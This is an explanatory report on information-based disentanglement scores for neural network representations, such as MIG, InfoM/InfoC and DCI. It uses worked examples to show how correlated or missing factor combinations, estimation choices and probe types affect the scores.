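# Measuring whether single units encode single variables: information-based disentanglement scores when the factors are correlated

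## What it means for one unit to encode one variable

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers that its later layers use. Researchers in *disentangled representation learning* look for lists in which different numbers stand for different properties of the input. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, give the example of face images, where one number would follow the size of the face, another the hairstyle and another the eye colour. Neuroscientists have asked for decades whether neurons represent properties in much the same way. Some neurons respond to a single meaningful variable, such as the orientation of an edge, and many others respond to mixtures of variables. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, point out that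 researchers now find both kinds of unit in artificial networks too.

A disentanglement score measures, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, how close a network comes to the ideal of one number per property. Researchers designed most of these scores for artificial data in which the properties vary independently. Properties in real data rarely vary independently, and the scores can then mislead in ways that are easy to miss.

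### Factors, units and codes

Suppose each picture in a dataset shows one object that is either small or large and either blue or red. Size and colour are the *factors* (also called "sources" or "concepts"), the labelled variables that describe the data. A *unit* is one coordinate of a network's representation. It may be a neuron, a latent dimension (one of the numbers in a model's learned internal description), or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (an add-on network that rewrites a model's activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero). The *code* for a picture is the vector of all the unit activities it produces.

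Every disentanglement score depends on which factors people choose. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) uses the example of a set of rectangles. Length and width describe each rectangle completely, but so do diagonal and width. The same network, with one unit for length and one for width, therefore has a perfect code if the labels are length and width, but a mixed one if the labels are diagonal and width.

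### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Research in this field relies mainly on three properties, named here as in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018). A code has *modularity* if each unit carries information about at most one factor. It has *compactness* if only one or a few units carry information about each factor. It has *explicitness* if a simple predictor can read the factors from the whole code. How simple the predictor must be is a matter of choice. Ridgeway and Mozer require a linear one because the next layer of a network usually begins with a weighted sum.

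A very small code can have one of the properties without another. Here *s* is size (0 for small, 1 for large), *c* is colour (0 for blue, 1 for red), and all four kinds of picture are equally common.

| Code | Small blue | Small red | Large blue | Large red | Modular | Compact | Explicit (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled: (*s*, *s*, *c*) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | no | yes |
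| Packed: *s* + 2*c* | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | no | yes | colour only |
| Rotated: (*s* + *c*, *s* − *c*) | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | no | no | yes |

In the doubled code, no unit mixes the factors, but two units encode size. The packed code encodes each factor in only one unit, but it uses the same unit for both. A threshold at 1.5 on that unit gives the colour, but no single threshold gives the size, because that requires separating 0 and 2 from 1 and 3. In the rotated code, both units mix size and colour, yet half the sum of the two units gives the size exactly and half their difference gives the colour.

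A code can also be modular without carrying any information about the factors. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, note that a network with the same output for every input is perfectly modular, because none of its units carries information about more than one factor. They conclude that modularity and explicitness together should define disentanglement. Ridgeway and Mozer had already reached the same view, and they deliberately leave out compactness. Their example is an object's orientation. A single unit that holds the angle jumps from 360° to 0° although the two orientations are identical, whereas two units that hold its sine and cosine change smoothly. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, add that some factors, such as facial expression, probably don't fit on one dimension.

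Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, observe that a network with more active units than factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact. If each of five active units encodes exactly one of four factors, as modularity requires, some factor must be encoded by more than one unit, which violates compactness. Hsu and colleagues prioritize modularity, which is sensible for interpreting a network. Someone who wants to delete information from the network has more reason to care about compactness, because other units may also encode that information.

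Papers use these terms inconsistently. Eastwood and Williams, who independently developed almost the same three criteria in the same year, call modularity "disentanglement", compactness "completeness" and explicitness "informativeness", hence the name DCI for their scores. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also treats modularity as the property that corresponds to disentanglement. But in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) say that disentanglement is usually defined as a one-to-one match between factors and units, which also requires compactness. According to *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), all the commonly used scores are based on this stricter notion, whereas *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) explicitly allows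 one factor to occupy several dimensions.

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) presents two definitions of disentanglement. The first requires that changing a single unit correspond to changing a single factor, and the second requires that changing a single factor change a single unit. Sepliarskaia and colleagues use rectangles to show that these requirements differ. A code whose units hold the length, the square of the length, the width and the cube of the width meets the first requirement but not the second. A code with only one unit that mixes length and width meets the second but not the first. Zhang and Sugiyama nevertheless describe modularity in their introduction as one factor changing one unit, which is how Sepliarskaia and colleagues describe completeness. Both vocabularies remain in use. For example, *Unsupervised Causal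 Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports both "explicitness" and "informativeness", each as the share of a factor's variance that a predictor explains, but with different predictors.

A modularity score compares the factors for one unit, while a compactness score compares the units for one factor. A score's published name doesn't reliably show which comparison it makes, so this report states the comparison for each score below.

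### Information in bits

Many of the scores measure "carries information about" in bits, through three quantities from information theory. The *entropy* of a variable is the uncertainty about its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, but a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

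$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains when *Y* is known. For example, if *X* is the result of the first of two fair coin tosses and *Y* is the total number of heads, then *Y* determines *X* when it is zero or two. Half the time *Y* is one, and *X* is still equally likely to be heads or tails. Knowing *Y* therefore removes, on average, half of the one bit of uncertainty about *X*.

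*Conditional mutual information* is the mutual information that remains once one knows the values of further variables:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z)$$

Once the second coin is known, the count reveals the first coin completely, so the count's information about the first coin rises from half a bit to one bit. Conditioning can also lower mutual information. If two people each write down the result of the same flip, their notes share one bit. Once the result is known, neither note adds anything about the other, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

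The first unit of the rotated code is equivalent to this coin count. It carries half a bit about size and half a bit about colour, and so does the second unit. In the doubled code, the first unit carries 1 bit about size and nothing about colour, which is what a modularity score should reward. The single unit of the packed code carries a full bit about each factor, even though no threshold on the unit can recover size. Mutual information measures what a perfect decoder could extract, however awkward the decoding, so explicitness must be measured separately.

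### Correlated factors and missing combinations

All of these examples used four equally common kinds of picture. The field's standard test sets are built the same way. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) lists the popular image collections dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D as having perfectly independent factors. Data can depart from this independence in two ways that are worth distinguishing.

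The factors may be correlated although every combination occurs:

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 10% |
| Large | 10% | 40% |

Or some combination may never occur:

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Small | one third | one third |
| Large | 0 | one third |

The two tables are similar in mutual information. Size and colour share 0.28 bits where every combination occurs and 0.25 bits where large blue objects are missing. In both cases, a unit that copies size and ignores colour still carries that much information about colour, because size predicts colour. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of a unit that encodes only the shape of a banana. It also indicates that the fruit is probably yellow, so a perfect encoder fails the plain definition of modularity. Dorrell and colleagues instead define a unit as modular if its activity is a function of at most one factor. Such a unit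 carries information about that factor alone when the factors are independent, but it can also carry information about other factors when they are correlated.

The tables differ in whether the data can distinguish a unit that responds to "large" from one that responds to "large and red". If 10% of the pictures show large blue objects, an investigator can check whether the unit behaves the same way on those as on large red ones. If no pictures show large blue objects, the two units behave identically on every picture in the set, and more pictures of the same three kinds will not help.

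The *joint support* is the set of factor combinations that occur in the data. Roth and colleagues say that the support *factorizes* when it contains every combination of the values that the factors take individually. Independent factors always have a factorized support, but factors with a factorized support can still be dependent. In an example from Roth and colleagues, photographs of cows mostly show grass and photographs of camels mostly show sand. Animal and background are heavily correlated, but the support is complete because a cow on sand is unlikely but possible. Träuble and colleagues use the example of people's foot length and body height, which are also correlated, though one can easily conceive of each varying without the other.

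Sometimes combinations of factor values are missing because an experimenter removed them. Eastwood and Williams generated 200,000 pictures of a teapot from five independently drawn factors, then set aside roughly 21,000 that showed reddish teapots from above, to test their models on unseen combinations later. The main DCI scores in their paper, which introduced DCI, therefore come from data with missing combinations. In other cases, the situation rules combinations out. Dorrell and colleagues compare two experiments that recorded from the entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation, while animals looked for rewards. In one, rewards were more likely in certain places but could appear anywhere, and the cells that track position kept a purely spatial code. In the other, the reward locations stayed fixed for the day, which ruled out many pairings of position and reward, and the cells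 responded to a mixture of both.

Physical laws can rule out nearly every combination of factor values. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit with four measurable factors: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current together fix the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. Even when every combination is possible, a data set of ordinary size will lack most of them if there are many factors. Twenty yes-or-no factors, for example, have more than a million combinations.

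### Why deletion raises the stakes

If a single unit held one capability and nothing else, an engineer could in principle eliminate only that capability by deleting the unit. This appeals to people who want to take, say, a dangerous skill out of a trained network. Here, a capability is *removable* if deleting certain units permanently eliminates it and leaves the network's other abilities intact.

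Being able to read a factor from one unit does not show that deleting the unit would remove the factor. Zhang and Sugiyama describe a code in which every unit holds a copy of all the factors. A reader can take the size from the first unit and the colour from the second, as if each factor had its own unit. But if the first unit is deleted, the size can still be read from the second. To certify that deleting certain units removes a capability, a score would have to rule out such copies and show that those units carry nothing that other abilities need. It would have to do this using data in which the capability and those other abilities may be correlated, or may always occur together.

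## Scores built from the mutual information between units and factors

One family of scores starts from a table of the mutual information between each factor and each unit, with one row per factor and one column per unit. These scores use nothing else about the network, so they differ only in how they reduce the table to a single number.

### Building the table

To fill in the table, an investigator runs the network on labelled data, records every unit's activity for each input, and estimates the mutual information $M_{ij}$, in bits, between each factor $s_i$ and each unit $z_j$.

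Raw bits are hard to compare across factors. In the dSprites images, an object has 6 possible sizes and 32 possible horizontal positions. A unit that determines the size exactly carries 2.58 bits about it, while a unit that determines the position exactly carries 5 bits. No unit can carry more information about a discrete factor than the factor's own entropy, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, divide by that entropy:

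$$\tilde M_{ij} = \frac{I(s_i;z_j)}{H(s_i)}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of uncertainty about the factor that knowing the unit's value removes. Hsu and colleagues use the same normalization. They do not normalize by the unit's entropy because, for a continuous unit, it depends on the unit's scale and can be negative.

Suppose there are two independent factors with an entropy of one bit each, so that raw and normalized values coincide, and a network has three units:

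| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor $s_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Factor $s_2$ | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Unit 1 nearly determines $s_1$. Units 2 and 3 each carry about half of the information in $s_2$, and unit 2 also carries a little about $s_1$. The second row adds up to 1.1 bits, more than the one bit of entropy in $s_2$, because units 2 and 3 carry some of the same information.

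### Four scores from one table

Chen and colleagues' score is the *mutual information gap*, or MIG. For each factor, it takes the highest value in the row, subtracts the second highest, and divides by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over all $K$ factors:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{M_{i(1)}-M_{i(2)}}{H(s_i)}$$

Here $M_{i(1)}$ and $M_{i(2)}$ are the two largest entries in row $i$. In the example, the gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for $s_1$ and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for $s_2$, so the MIG is 0.45.

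The *modularity score* of Ridgeway and Mozer works down the columns. For each unit, they construct a template, the ideal column that has the unit's largest entry in the same place and zeros everywhere else. They then measure how far the real column departs from it. If $i^*$ is the factor about which unit $j$ carries the most information, the unit's modularity is

$$1-\frac{\sum_{i\neq i^*}M_{ij}^2}{M_{i^*j}^2\,(K-1)}$$

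A unit's score is 1 if it carries information about only one factor, and 0 if it carries the same amount about all of them. Units 1 and 3 match their templates exactly, so they score 1. Unit 2 scores 1 − 0.1²/0.6² = 0.97, so the average over the three units is 0.99.

Hsu and colleagues define two scores with the same construction. *InfoM*, for modularity, divides the largest entry in each column by the sum of the column and averages over the $D$ units. With $K$ factors, this ratio can't fall below $1/K$, the value for a unit that carries equal shares of every factor, so they rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

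$$\text{InfoM}=\frac{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j}\frac{\max_i \tilde M_{ij}}{\sum_i \tilde M_{ij}}-\frac{1}{K}}{1-\frac{1}{K}}$$

*InfoC*, for compactness, is the same calculation on the rows:

$$\text{InfoC}=\frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\frac{\max_j \tilde M_{ij}}{\sum_j \tilde M_{ij}}-\frac{1}{D}}{1-\frac{1}{D}}$$

In the example, the column ratios are 1, 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 1. Their average is 0.95, which rescales to an InfoM of 0.90. The row ratios are 0.9/1.0 = 0.90 and 0.6/1.1 = 0.55. Their average is 0.72, which rescales to an InfoC of 0.58.

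| Score | What it compares | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | the top two units for each factor | compactness | 0.45 |
| InfoC | all units for each factor | compactness | 0.58 |
| Modularity score | all factors for each unit, squared | modularity | 0.99 |
| InfoM | all factors for each unit | modularity | 0.90 |

The scores disagree mostly because some compare values within rows and others within columns. Two units share $s_2$ almost equally, which lowers both compactness scores but not the modularity scores, because a unit can be devoted to $s_2$ even if another unit is too. The only flaw in the columns is the 0.1 bits that unit 2 carries about $s_1$. Squaring makes it almost negligible in the modularity score, but InfoM counts it in full.

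### A compactness score with another name

MIG does not measure modularity, which is what most of the field means by "disentanglement", because it never compares two factors for the same unit. Chen and colleagues nevertheless present it as a measure of disentanglement, and many later papers report it as one.

Chen and colleagues use a gap because simply averaging the best unit's share of each factor would miss two cases, rotation and duplication. In the rotated code from the previous section, the best unit's share of each factor is 0.5, which looks fairly good, but the other unit's share is the same, so the gap is 0. If two units both hold the size, the best unit's share is a perfect 1, but the gap is again 0.

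The MIG does not check in either case whether one unit is the best unit for several factors. The packed code has a single unit that holds *s* + 2*c*, and adding a constant unit provides a runner-up. The packed unit carries one bit about size and one about colour, and the constant unit carries none. The MIG is therefore 1, the highest possible value, even though one unit encodes both factors. The doubled code (*s*, *s*, *c*), which is perfectly modular, has a MIG of only 0.5.

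Chen and colleagues write in their conclusion that MIG enforces compactness "in addition to disentanglement". Hsu and colleagues say that it measures only compactness, and the packed code supports this. They also object to the name "mutual information gap" because one can take a gap along either the rows or the columns.

Carbonneau and colleagues tested the scores on artificial codes with known properties. One code held the sine and cosine of four angles, the kind of code that Ridgeway and Mozer recommend for orientation. It got a modularity score of 1.0 and a MIG of 0.0, so someone who read the MIG as a measure of disentanglement would have rejected it.

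The distinction also affects which trained networks score higher. Chen and colleagues introduced MIG in the same paper as the β-TCVAE, a variational autoencoder. This kind of network compresses each input into a few noisy latent dimensions and then reconstructs it, and the β-TCVAE's training also penalizes statistical dependence between those dimensions. Hsu and colleagues compared the β-TCVAE with their own quantized-latent autoencoder, in which each unit can take only ten learned values. On the Shapes3D images, their model scored higher on modularity (InfoM of 0.95 against 0.61) but lower on compactness (InfoC of 0.55 against 0.62). The same was true of the averages over four datasets, which were 0.76 against 0.58 for modularity and 0.50 against 0.59 for compactness. Hsu and colleagues had expected this, because in their view a penalty on dependence between units essentially optimizes for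 compactness.

A low MIG can reveal a second copy of information that someone wants to delete, but a high MIG doesn't rule one out. Suppose size and colour are independent and a code has three units. Unit 1 holds the size, unit 2 holds the colour, and unit 3 is active only for small red and large blue objects. Unit 3 on its own carries no information about size, since half of the objects that activate it are small and half are large, and it carries none about colour either. The row for size is therefore (1, 0, 0) and the row for colour is (0, 1, 0), so MIG and InfoC are both exactly 1. But if an engineer deletes unit 1, units 2 and 3 together still reveal the size, because a red object must be small if it activates unit 3 and large if it doesn't. No score built from this table can detect such a copy, because each cell measures only one unit.

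### Gaps, squares and ratios

A gap uses only the top two entries in a row. Carbonneau and colleagues constructed one code with two copies of each of four factors, and another with four copies of each of two factors. Both codes have eight units and got a MIG of 0.0, although the second is clearly less compact. InfoC would give them different scores, because the best unit accounts for half of the row total in the first code and a quarter in the second. These shares rescale to 0.43 and 0.14.

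The same issue arises in the columns. The table below applies three formulas to single units in a dataset with ten independent one-bit factors. The "gap" is how much more information the unit carries about its top factor than about its second.

| Information the unit carries | Gap | Modularity score | InfoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 bits about one factor only | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 bits about one factor, 0.1 bits about each of the other nine | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
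| 0.5 bits about each of two factors | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 bits about each of the ten factors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The unit in the second row carries as much information about the other nine factors combined as about its main factor. The gap uses only one of the nine small entries. The modularity score includes all nine but squares the entries, so each small one counts for only 1/81 as much as the main one. InfoM adds them up without squaring and falls to 0.44. Hsu and colleagues chose a ratio because the smaller entries matter too. For deletion, InfoM's low score is the more useful warning, because removing this unit could slightly damage nine other abilities.

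The third row shows another weakness of the modularity score. A unit that encodes two factors equally still gets 0.89, because the formula divides by the number of other factors, here nine, and the unit encodes none of the remaining eight. The more factors a dataset has, the less encoding a second factor lowers a unit's score.

The modularity score also uses raw bits. Suppose the only two factors are the size and horizontal position of dSprites objects, and one unit determines both exactly. This unit is as mixed as possible, so InfoM, which uses normalized entries, gives it 0. The modularity score gives it 1 − (2.58/5)² = 0.73, only because position has more possible values than size.

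Ratios ignore how much information a unit carries. A unit with 0.01 bits about one factor and nothing about any other has perfect modularity under both formulas. Carbonneau and colleagues gradually replaced a perfect code with random noise and found that the modularity score remained too high even when only noise was left, because the score divides by the largest entry even when every entry is tiny. Hsu and colleagues remove inactive units before computing InfoM, and they define a continuous unit as inactive if its range is less than a twentieth of the largest range. This removes units that barely vary, but not units that vary for reasons unrelated to any factor. Both papers therefore report explicitness alongside modularity (Hsu and colleagues call their version InfoE).

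Several later scores try to repair MIG. Carbonneau and colleagues describe three of them:

- **MIG-sup** takes the gap along the columns, between a unit's top two factors, and so adds the missing measure of modularity. Its inventors meant researchers to report it alongside MIG. In the three-unit example the column gaps are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives 0.63.
- **JEMMIG** keeps MIG's comparison of the top two units and adds the joint entropy of the factor and its best unit. That entropy rises if the unit holds anything beyond the factor, so the packed code no longer looks perfect. Lower values are better unless one rescales the score.
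- **DCIMIG** also starts from the column gaps, but assigns each gap to the unit's main factor and keeps only the largest gap for each factor. A factor that isn't the main factor of any unit counts as zero, so a code can't score well by encoding one factor and neglecting the others. The example gets (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70.

None of the three is a complete fix. All rely on gaps or on a single best unit. DCIMIG gave a perfect 1.0 to the codes with two and four copies of each factor, so it does not detect duplicates. MIG-sup averages over "meaningful" units, and Carbonneau and colleagues found no objective threshold for deciding which units are meaningful.

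Their experiment with missing labels shows why the threshold matters. They took a perfect code for eight factors and computed the scores with labels for fewer and fewer of them. The code never changed, but MIG-sup and the modularity score fell because both averages included units whose factors no longer had labels. MIG remained stable because it averages only over labelled factors. The extra units carry no information about those factors, so they don't change the gaps. Few real datasets have labels for everything a network represents, so this is a serious problem for scores that average over all units.

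The model a researcher keeps can depend on which of these scores they use. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 versions of one autoencoder on each of two image datasets and ranked the versions by each score. The rankings often correlated only weakly, and some correlated negatively.

### Estimating the entries

Everything so far assumes that the entries in the table are correct. In practice, one has to estimate them from a limited sample, and most units have continuous activities.

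The usual solution is *binning*. One divides the unit's range into intervals, counts how often each interval occurs together with each factor value, and treats the resulting proportions as probabilities:

$$\hat I(s;z)=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here *a* runs over the factor's values and *b* over the bins. Ridgeway and Mozer used 20 bins of equal width. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott and colleagues, 2020) says the field's standard software library does the same for both MIG and the modularity score, spacing the bins evenly between the unit's lowest and highest values.

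The number of bins limits the estimated mutual information between a unit and a factor. Twenty bins have an entropy of at most 4.32 bits, so the estimate can't exceed that. A unit that perfectly copies the horizontal position in dSprites carries 5 bits, but its normalized entry is at most 4.32/5, or about 0.86. That factor's contribution to MIG therefore has the same limit, even for an ideal code.

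Extreme choices make the estimate meaningless. With a single bin, the unit looks constant and every entry is zero. With bins so narrow that each holds at most one picture, knowing the bin always identifies the picture and therefore the factor. Even a unit of pure noise then seems to determine every factor completely. (Carbonneau and colleagues describe the two extremes the other way round, with a maximum for one bin and low values for many, but the formula above, which they also give, does not behave that way.)

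Between these extremes, a limited sample still inflates the entries. If a unit and a factor are truly independent, chance differences in the counts make the estimate positive. For $B$ bins, $V$ factor values and $N$ pictures, the average error is roughly

$$\frac{(B-1)(V-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

With 20 bins and 10 factor values, this is about 0.12 bits for 1,000 pictures, 0.012 bits for 10,000 and 0.001 bits for 100,000. Klindt and colleagues used 10,000 samples for most of their scores but 100,000 for MIG and the modularity score, to stabilize the entropy estimates.

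Bin placement also affects the scores. In theory, stretching or squeezing a unit's scale doesn't change its mutual information with a factor. Carbonneau and colleagues tested this with perfect codes in which each unit always rose with its factor, but along an increasingly curved line. As the curvature increased, more of the samples fell into the middle equal-width bins, and the information-based scores dropped even though the codes were still perfect. Bins with equal numbers of samples avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the values.

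Chen and colleagues computed the required probabilities without binning the units. For each picture, a variational autoencoder provides a probability distribution for every latent dimension. They averaged these distributions over all pictures with the same factor value, using 10,000 samples for each value. Most networks provide no such distributions. Klindt and colleagues also trained variational autoencoders but scored only the mean of each distribution. The "MIG" reported in two papers can therefore measure somewhat different things, even for similar models.

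A *nearest-neighbour* method dispenses with bins for any network. The best-known one is the KSG estimator, named after Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger. Hsu and colleagues use a variant by Brian Ross for pairs with one discrete and one continuous variable, which works as follows:

1. Take one picture and look only at pictures with the same factor value. Find the *k*-th nearest of them, measured by the unit's activity.
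2. Count how many pictures of any factor value lie within that distance. Call this number *m*.
3. Repeat for every picture and compare the counts with what one would expect if the unit ignored the factor.

If $N$ is the total number of pictures and $N_n$ is the number that share picture *n*'s factor value, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat I \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{N\,k}{N_n\,m_n}$$

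The exact version replaces the logarithms with a closely related function that corrects for small counts.

For example, suppose that half of 1,000 objects are large and *k* is 3. The search starts from a large object and widens until it includes three other large ones. If the unit encodes size, no small objects lie within that distance, so *m* is 3 and the estimate is log₂(1000 × 3 / (500 × 3)) = 1 bit. If the unit ignores size, the search also includes about three small objects, so *m* is about 6 and the estimate is about 0. The distances are short where samples are dense and long where they are sparse, and nobody has to choose a bin width.

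Hsu and colleagues tested binning and the nearest-neighbour estimator on three models with continuous units. InfoM and InfoC changed drastically with the binning strategy, and the team saw no clear way to choose one. With the nearest-neighbour estimator, both scores barely changed with *k*, and the team settled on *k* = 3. This stability is a good reason to prefer the estimator, but its estimates could still be off, and they can't be checked because the correct values for trained models are unknown. The team's own model needs neither method, because its units take only ten values and plain counting is enough.

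### The plain scores on robot data

Researchers still apply these scores to natural data. *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses MIG and the modularity score to evaluate latent action models, networks that infer a compact description of the action between two successive video frames. Robots can use these descriptions to learn from videos that have no record of motor commands. Earlier models put everything into one code, whereas GDLAM divides the code into four groups trained to represent different things.

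The factors in this evaluation are the seven dimensions of a real robot's movement, six for the motion of its hand and one for its gripper. Yang and colleagues scored the models on 5,000 recorded movements, using 20 bins with equal numbers of samples. GDLAM reached a modularity of 0.86 and a MIG of 0.68, compared with 0.58 and 0.37 for the best of five earlier models.

The lead in modularity partly reflects how Yang and colleagues applied the score. They pooled the information within each group before they used the formula, and they treated the entire code of each earlier model as one group. A single group that carries equal information about all seven dimensions of movement gets a modularity of 0, however well its individual units separate them. GDLAM's four groups have a built-in advantage. They can't cover seven dimensions with one each, but if three groups carried two dimensions each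 in equal amounts and the fourth carried one, the score would be 0.875. GDLAM's 0.86 is therefore compatible with most of its groups mixing two dimensions.

Yang and colleagues also make no correction for correlated factors. Each entry in their table is the plain mutual information between a unit and one dimension of movement. They neither account for the other dimensions nor select movements so that the dimensions become independent. But the dimensions of a robot's movement are unlikely to be independent. For instance, a hand descending towards an object is probably more likely to close its gripper soon afterwards. A unit that tracked only the descent would then look less modular than it is, like the unit that encodes only a banana's shape.

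## Scores built from trained predictors: DCI and explicitness

If a robot hand's descent is correlated with the state of its gripper, the unit for descent shares mutual information with the gripper, even if another unit encodes the gripper exactly. The DCI scores of Eastwood and Williams are instead based on how much a trained predictor, or *probe*, relies on each unit when it predicts one factor from the whole code. If the gripper has its own unit, the probe for the gripper gains little from using the unit for descent.

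### From probe to score

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Train one probe for each of the $K$ factors, with all $D$ units as input.
2. Read from each probe how important every unit is for its prediction. Scale these importances so that they add up to 1 for each factor. The result is a table with an entry $R_{ij}$ for factor *i* and unit *j*.
3. For each unit, divide its importances by their total, which gives shares $p_{ij}$. The unit's *disentanglement* (modularity, in the terms used here) is one minus the entropy of these shares:

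$$d_j = 1+\sum_i p_{ij}\log_K p_{ij}$$

4. Average over units, weighting each by its part of the total importance, $\rho_j=\frac{1}{K}\sum_i R_{ij}$.
5. For each factor, calculate the *completeness* (compactness) in the same way from its own importances, and take the plain average over factors:

$$c_i = 1+\sum_j R_{ij}\log_D R_{ij}$$

6. Report how well the probes predict the factors, which is the *informativeness*. Eastwood and Williams give the prediction error, so lower is better, but later papers usually turn it round.

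Here is a small example:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor $s_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Factor $s_2$ | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Units 1 and 3 each matter for only one factor, so their disentanglement is 1. Unit 2 has shares of 1/7 and 6/7, whose entropy is 0.59, so its disentanglement is 0.41. Weighting the three units by 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 gives an average of 0.79. Completeness is 0.70 for $s_1$ and 0.39 for $s_2$, or 0.55 on average.

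Unit 2 had the same two entries, 0.1 and 0.6, in the earlier table of mutual information, where it got 0.97 from the modularity score and 0.71 from InfoM's rule. DCI's score is lower because even a small share adds a lot of entropy. Entropy also depends on how many factors share the unit. With ten factors, InfoM gave 0.44 both to a unit split evenly between two factors and to a unit with half of its information on one factor and the rest spread over the other nine. With the same numbers as importances, DCI gives 0.70 to the evenly split unit and 0.22 to the other. Carbonneau and colleagues consider DCI the best score for distinguishing a unit that mixes two factors from one that mixes all of them.

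The weights in step 4 solve the problem that inactive units cause for the modularity score and MIG-sup. A unit that no probe uses gets almost no weight, so nobody has to choose a threshold for inactive units. This is why the DCI scores did not drop much in Carbonneau and colleagues' experiment with missing labels.

### What a probe can leave out

In the dataset where 80% of the objects are either small and blue or large and red, a code with one unit for size and one for colour has 0.28 bits of information about colour in its size unit. But a linear probe for colour that receives both units gives the size unit a weight of zero, because it adds nothing to the colour unit. DCI disentanglement is then 1, which is the correct score for this code. A unit's importance roughly measures what it adds to the other units, whereas an entry in the mutual information table measures the information the unit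 carries on its own.

This only works if the probe can recover colour accurately from the colour unit. Suppose the unit also contains random noise with a quarter of the variance of colour. Size then helps predict colour, and an ordinary least-squares probe assigns about 17% of the importance to the size unit, even though that unit encodes only size. The same can happen without noise if the colour unit encodes colour in a form the probe can't decode.

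The probe's type matters too. Eastwood and Williams use two:

- **Lasso** is linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The importance of a unit is the size of its weight.
- A **random forest** averages many decision trees, each of which predicts the factor through a series of thresholds on single units. Eastwood and Williams count how often the trees split on a unit. Most later work uses *Gini importance*, which measures how much those splits improve the prediction.

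Lasso tends to drop a correlated unit that adds nothing to the prediction. A forest may keep it, because many implementations use only a random subset of units at each split. If the colour unit isn't in the subset, the size unit is the best substitute.

A probe can also leave out a genuine copy of a factor. Carbonneau and colleagues computed DCI on the codes with two and four copies of each factor. Both codes got a perfect compactness of 1.0 with lasso, but 0.7 and 0.4 with a random forest. Carbonneau and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to the lasso penalty. But for exact copies, the penalty is the same however the probe divides the weight between them, so the scores depend on the fitting algorithm, and common algorithms put all the weight on one copy.

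A forest can also miss copies. In the earlier three-unit code, unit 1 holds the size, and units 2 and 3 together hold a hidden copy of it. A tree that predicts size can split once on unit 1 and stop, so disentanglement and completeness are both 1 despite the copy. For deletion, missing a copy is the more serious mistake. Zero importance may mean that a unit only looked relevant because of a correlation, or that it is part of a copy the probe didn't use, and the score is the same in both cases.

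### How much the choice of probe matters

Eastwood and Williams used both probes to score the same four codes for their teapot pictures. The codes came from principal component analysis (PCA, a classical linear method), a variational autoencoder (VAE), a β-VAE (a VAE with a stronger limit on the information in its code) and InfoGAN (an image generator trained so that part of its input can be recovered from the picture).

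| Code | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Every code looks more disentangled with the forest than with lasso. InfoGAN has a clear lead with lasso. With the forest, the β-VAE comes close to InfoGAN, and both VAEs move ahead of it in prediction.

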